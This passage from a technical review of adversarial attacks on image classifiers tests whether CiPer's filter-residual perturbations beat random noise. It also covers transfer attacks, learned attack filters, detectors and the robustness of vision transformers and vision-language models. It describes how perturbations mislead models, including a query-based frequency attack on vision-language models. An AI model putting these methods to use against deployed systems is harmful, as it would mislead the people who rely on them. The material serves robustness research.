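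*Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) also produces a low-frequency perturbation, mostly very gradual changes in brightness, but does so by altering the compressed code from which a generative network generates the image. The perturbation transfers strongly between architectures. *IDATA* (2026) also alters a generative model's internal code, but it splits the code with a wavelet transform and changes only the coarse part. At the same visual quality, this transferred better than changing the whole code.

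These results are only loosely comparable with WaveTransform's LL attack. *IDATA*'s coarse subband is part of the code, so a coarse change to it can still move a sharp edge in the finished picture. *Latent Transfer Attack* produces much smoother patterns than LL allows. Both attacks use a generative network that has learned what pictures look like, which could itself help the perturbations transfer.

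*Season* (2026) criticises earlier transfer attacks for suppressing much of the high-frequency signal, which carries fine detail, and directs that signal at background textures instead. *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) disturbs high-frequency information while working out which features a network depends on. The resulting perturbation can still be low-frequency, because the frequencies an attacker disturbs during the search need not be the ones changed in the final image.

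*Frame the adversary* (2026) spreads its perturbation over selected directions in the frequency spectrum to match the models' sensitivities, and reports better transfer than the spatial and frequency-based attacks it was compared with. If that result holds more widely, attackers would need to consider a pattern's orientation and arrangement as well as whether it is coarse or fine. Four subbands capture only a little information about orientation and arrangement.

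## Is the image's own noise special, or would any distortion do as much damage?

Vatsa's group gave two reasons for CiPer's success. First, networks depend on fine, high-frequency detail, so adding or removing some of it misleads them. Second, developers build defences against perturbations computed from a network and overlook noise that looks natural.

Alternatively, CiPer may cause errors simply because it is an ordinary distortion, with no special role for the image's own noise. Image classifiers make more mistakes on grainy, blurred or foggy photos, and CiPer with a smoothing filter is a kind of sharpening or blurring.

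The explanations overlap, because blur could do harm by removing detail that a network needs. One way to tell them apart is to replace the filter residual with random noise of the same size that is unrelated to the picture. If the residual is special, the noise should do much less damage.

### CiPer against random noise

Agarwal and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. These are the drops in VGG-16's accuracy, in percentage points:

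| Dataset | Gaussian noise | CiPer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 17.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.5 | 14.4 |

CiPer did nearly six times as much damage on CIFAR-10 and about three times as much on CIFAR-100. That would be good evidence against the rival explanation if the changes were equal in size, but the paper doesn't say that they were, and weak enough noise will do less damage than almost any attack.

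Even at equal size, a comparison with random noise wouldn't settle the question, because random noise has a different mix of frequencies from a residual and doesn't follow the picture's edges. A better control would add the residual of a different photo, scaled to the same size, which has roughly the same mix of frequencies but edges in the wrong places. If that did as much harm as the picture's own residual, there would be little reason to think the picture's own noise was special.

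### From random noise to adversarial examples

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) set out the theory behind the rival explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They treat an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding pixel values.

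Suppose a classifier is linear, so that a flat boundary separates the images it gets right from its errors. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. The distance from the clean image to the nearest error is then

d = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹ is −2.33, so noise with σ = 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, implies that the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A CIFAR image has 3,072 values, so its noisy copies are about 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 away, about 24 times as far as the nearest error. A change of 0.23 spread evenly over the image would move each value by about 1/255.

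The gap is so large because random noise is barely aligned with the model's weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues had argued.

Neural networks aren't linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. For each image they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. In one example, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet model classify a photo of a panda as "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts such an error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189.

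They also used the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its error region. It implies that at least half of the noisy images lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A developer can therefore protect noisy images from small perturbations only by making errors in noise extremely rare. The theorem covers only noisy images, so the claim about clean ones rests on the experiments.

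CiPer doesn't target any network, but by the same arithmetic, even a slight alignment with the direction toward the decision boundary could be enough to change a prediction. In the CIFAR example, a perturbation of the same length as the noise crosses the boundary if its component in that direction is at least 4.2% of its length. For random noise, the component is typically 1.8%. A residual that follows edges could easily align with a network's weights that much better than random noise does. So even if CiPer does more damage than noise of equal size, the cause could be a slight alignment that other edge-like patterns share.

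"Any distortion" is too broad a form of the rival explanation, though. Ford and colleagues also trained an ImageNet network on noisy photos and tested it on other distortions. Its accuracy, averaged over five levels of severity, changed as follows:

| Distortion | Ordinary training | Training with Gaussian noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Glass blur | 26.4% | 39.4% |
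| Defocus blur | 40.3% | 43.4% |
| Fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |

Training on noise made networks much better at handling noise, but it barely helped with defocus blur and made fog and contrast changes harder. Adversarial training also made contrast changes harder on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under the most severe change was 55%, compared with 85% for an ordinary model. Networks seem to have several partly separate weaknesses, so CiPer-S could do more damage than random noise because it blurs the image, even if the image's own noise isn't special.

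Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, found a difference between ordinary and adversarial errors that the half-space picture leaves out. On an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near the true border between the classes, on images that people also found hard. Adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When Kindermans and Staats restricted the attacker to images that the task could really produce, 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, which fits Ford and colleagues' account. If the 90% result carried over to photos, an attack that kept its images natural would miss most of the errors it could otherwise cause, which would count against the idea that natural-looking noise is especially effective. But photos are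 far more varied than the images in this task, so the result may not carry over.

### A comparison at equal PSNR

Warnecke and Rieck ran a fairer test in May 2026. They observed that maps of the pixels most important to a network's answer often look like edge drawings. Under certain conditions, such a map equals the network's gradient, so an edge drawing might partly replace the gradient without anyone having to compute it.

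Their first attack uses the Sobel filter, which measures how steeply brightness changes at each pixel. They multiplied the filter's output by a chosen strength and subtracted it from all three colour channels. Adding it worked almost as well. They tested the attack on VGG-13, ResNet-50 and Inception-V3, all trained on ImageNet, using 5,000 photos from ImageNet V2, a separate collection. An attack counted as a success if it changed the network's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

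They then replaced the edges with Gaussian noise and adjusted its strength until the altered images had the same PSNR. The noise did more damage than the edges on VGG, as much on ResNet and slightly less on Inception. This is the best direct evidence for the rival explanation, that any distortion of similar strength would do as much damage.

Warnecke and Rieck advise caution because the noise changes every pixel, while the edge attack changes only a small part of the image. PSNR depends on the average squared change over the whole picture, regardless of where the change falls. People notice grain in a clear sky more easily than a slightly darker outline, so noise with the same PSNR may be more visible than the edge attack.

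The edge attack also resembles CiPer but doesn't replicate it. The Sobel result is never negative, so subtracting it darkens both sides of an edge. CiPer's equation keeps the sign of the residual, so CiPer-S softens the edge and leaves the average brightness about the same. If the group took absolute values, as the CiPer paper's wording suggests, the two attacks are more alike. Warnecke and Rieck made their noise one-sided too, so it darkens the whole image, which ordinary Gaussian noise doesn't do. Their photos were also much larger than the CIFAR images on which CiPer did more damage than noise.

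In their second attack, an optimiser chooses the numbers in a small filter so that adding the filter's output to a set of training photos raises the network's loss as much as possible, with a penalty for large numbers. At a PSNR of 20, the edge filter succeeded on 27% of photos against VGG, while a learned 3×3 filter trained on only 100 photos succeeded on 56%. With 1,000 training photos, the success rate doubled on ResNet and tripled on Inception.

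A PSNR of 20 allows a large change, equivalent to moving every pixel value by about 25 steps out of 255. Any perturbation within the common bound of 8/255 has a PSNR of at least 30.

Learning a filter requires access to a model's gradients, but the filter also works on other models. At a PSNR of 20, the filter learned on VGG was 102% as successful on ResNet as ResNet's own filter, and 96% as successful on Inception as Inception's own. Transfer in other directions was weaker. The Inception filter was 69% as successful on ResNet as ResNet's own.

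The learned filter values give the group's first explanation some support. One of the ResNet filters has −1.00 in the centre, about 0.80 at the four sides and about −0.53 at the corners. These values nearly cancel, so the filter barely changes flat areas. It acts between five and six times as strongly on a one-pixel checkerboard as on one-pixel stripes. CiPer with a 3×3 average also ignores flat areas, but it acts more strongly on the stripes than on the checkerboard. So optimisation over all 3×3 filters produced one that targets fine detail, as the group would expect, though not the kind that CiPer changes most. However, a filter this small can do little else, because it can change coarse content only by making all of it stronger or weaker.

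The wrong answers suggest that lost detail is not their only cause. With a 5×5 filter and a PSNR of 30, 39.1% of the successful attacks on ResNet made it classify the photo as "window screen", one of 1,000 possible classes. The filter had apparently laid a faint mesh over the photos, which is closer to adding a false texture than to showing that the network needs the real one.

### Can a detector recognise camera noise?

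The group's second reason, that defences overlook natural-looking noise, is about defences, and in 2022 the group tested it with detectors. Agarwal, Ratha and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Robustness Connection Between Artificial and Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 3,000 clean ImageNet photos and 24,000 adversarial images, 3,000 for each of eight types:

- FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which compute perturbations from a network
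- ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photos that networks tend to misclassify, and ImageNet-A-Plus, a version with the photos cropped to reduce background clutter
- an attack that shifts a photo's colours
- CiPer-P and CiPer-S

They trained five convolutional networks to separate clean images from one type of adversarial image, using half the images for training and half for testing. They scored the networks by AUC, the chance that a network rates a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing.

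When the test images came from the same attack as the training images, the detectors caught CiPer almost perfectly. DeepFool was the hardest to catch. Scores were much lower for unfamiliar attacks, even between the two versions of CiPer:

| Detector | Trained on CiPer-P, tested on CiPer-S | Trained on CiPer-S, tested on CiPer-P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 70.4% | 62.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.6% | 94.0% |
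| MobileNet | 87.1% | 86.2% |
| Inception-V3 | 62.6% | 82.6% |
| Xception | 46.8% | 40.2% |

A detector that had learned only to measure the amount of fine detail would score below 50% here, because after training on sharpened photos it would rate blurred photos as less likely to be altered than clean ones. Xception's scores are consistent with such a detector. DenseNet-121 and MobileNet must have learned to detect some trace that both sharpening and blurring leave.

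The detection results also show a partial link between CiPer and gradient attacks. After training on PGD images, the five networks averaged 82% on CiPer-P and 77% on CiPer-S. When trained on either version of CiPer and tested on PGD, they averaged 63%. So the altered images share some traces, but the traces a detector can use may not be what makes a classifier fail.

The group's other follow-up of 2022 widened the collection to 19 attack algorithms and almost 60,000 images. It included five kinds of random noise at low strength, which makes it more relevant to the rival explanation. It also made six versions of CiPer by adding or subtracting the residual from each of three filters. A VGG-16 detector trained on each CiPer version identified it with at least 98.27% accuracy, compared with 61.33% for DeepFool. Whether the residual was added or subtracted mattered more than which filter produced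 it. After training on images with an added Laplacian residual, the detector scored more than 86% on images with an added Laplacian-of-Gaussian residual, but 49.5%, no better than guessing, when the same residual was subtracted.

When detectors were trained on one broad category of images and tested on another, such as random noise and CiPer, most accuracies were close to 60%, so CiPer images don't much resemble noisy ones to a detector. This fits the group's claim that a defence built for one kind of perturbation will miss another. But accuracy fell to about this level for every category, including the gradient attacks, so the result doesn't set CiPer apart. Detectors trained on examples of the attack they were tested on caught CiPer far more easily than DeepFool, so looking natural to a person doesn't seem to make the noise hard for a network to find.

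### Vision transformers and vision-language models

All the classifiers that the group attacked with CiPer were convolutional networks. Many newer systems, including most vision-language models, use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and relate every patch to the others. Ordinary distortions still cause errors in these models, but mild noise and sharpening now have little effect, and distortions that move or rebuild detail do the most damage.

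Kim, Kim and Lee found an early sign of the difference in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They used the Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). They then used gradients to attack the magnitudes, the phases or the pixels directly. The pixel attack was the most effective against the convolutional ResNets, while the phase attack was the most effective against most of the transformers, especially at low frequencies.

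CiPer with an averaging filter and φ = 0.5 makes each wave stronger or weaker but doesn't shift it, so it doesn't target the transformers' weakest point in this test. Kim and colleagues also mention an attack, very likely the group's component swapping, that swaps one of an image's wavelet components with the corresponding component of another image. If that description is right, some of the swapped material comes from outside the original image.

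Blur can reduce transformers' accuracy. *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026) tested classifiers on images of single cells only 40 pixels wide. Transformers were the most accurate models on both clean and blurred images, but their accuracy fell most steeply as the blur increased. Moderate blur did little harm to any of the models, even on images this small. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in which the design of the image encoder strongly affected sensitivity to blur.

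*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) finds that vision-language models are fairly robust to many common distortions, presumably because their huge training sets contain many imperfect photos, but that noise, motion blur, defocus and snow affect them more. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements. It tests 11 open models with up to 30 billion parameters on 49 distortions, most of them at three strengths. The main results are averages for nine of the models on MMBench, whose questions are hard to answer without seeing the picture.

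Mild Gaussian noise barely changed accuracy, raising it by 0.1 or 0.2 points. Mild sharpening and mild Gaussian blur, the nearest equivalents of CiPer-P and CiPer-S, were not among the five most harmful mild distortions for any of the nine models. Given the scores of the five most harmful, neither can have lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.8 points.

Mild glass blur, which displaces neighbouring pixels as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8.1 points on average, but stronger glass blur did less harm. The strongest version of a resizing operation did the most damage, lowering scores by 26.3 to 33.9 points depending on the model. Saxena and colleagues hypothesize that such distortions scramble the contents of the patches that a transformer works with, while noise and compression leave the layout intact. Heavy shot noise, the grain of photos taken in low light, still lowered Gemma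 3's score by 12.9 points and the Qwen3-VL models' scores by about 5.

These results count against the simplest forms of both explanations. The effects of mild noise and mild glass blur differ by eight points, so distortions do not all do the same damage. Heavy JPEG compression discards much of an image's fine detail but lowered the Qwen3-VL models' scores by only 0.3 points, which is evidence against fine detail being the main weakness.

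Small frequency changes may still do a lot of damage when the attacker can query the model. In *On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) attacked five models from the Qwen and BLIP families without using their gradients. At each step they tried several barely visible changes to an image's frequencies and kept the one that moved the model's answer furthest in the desired direction. High-frequency changes altered the models' judgements of whether a picture was real or AI-generated, and mid-frequency changes made captions shorter and less informative. CiPer has no such feedback, so the success of this search is little evidence of how well a fixed filter would work against the same models.
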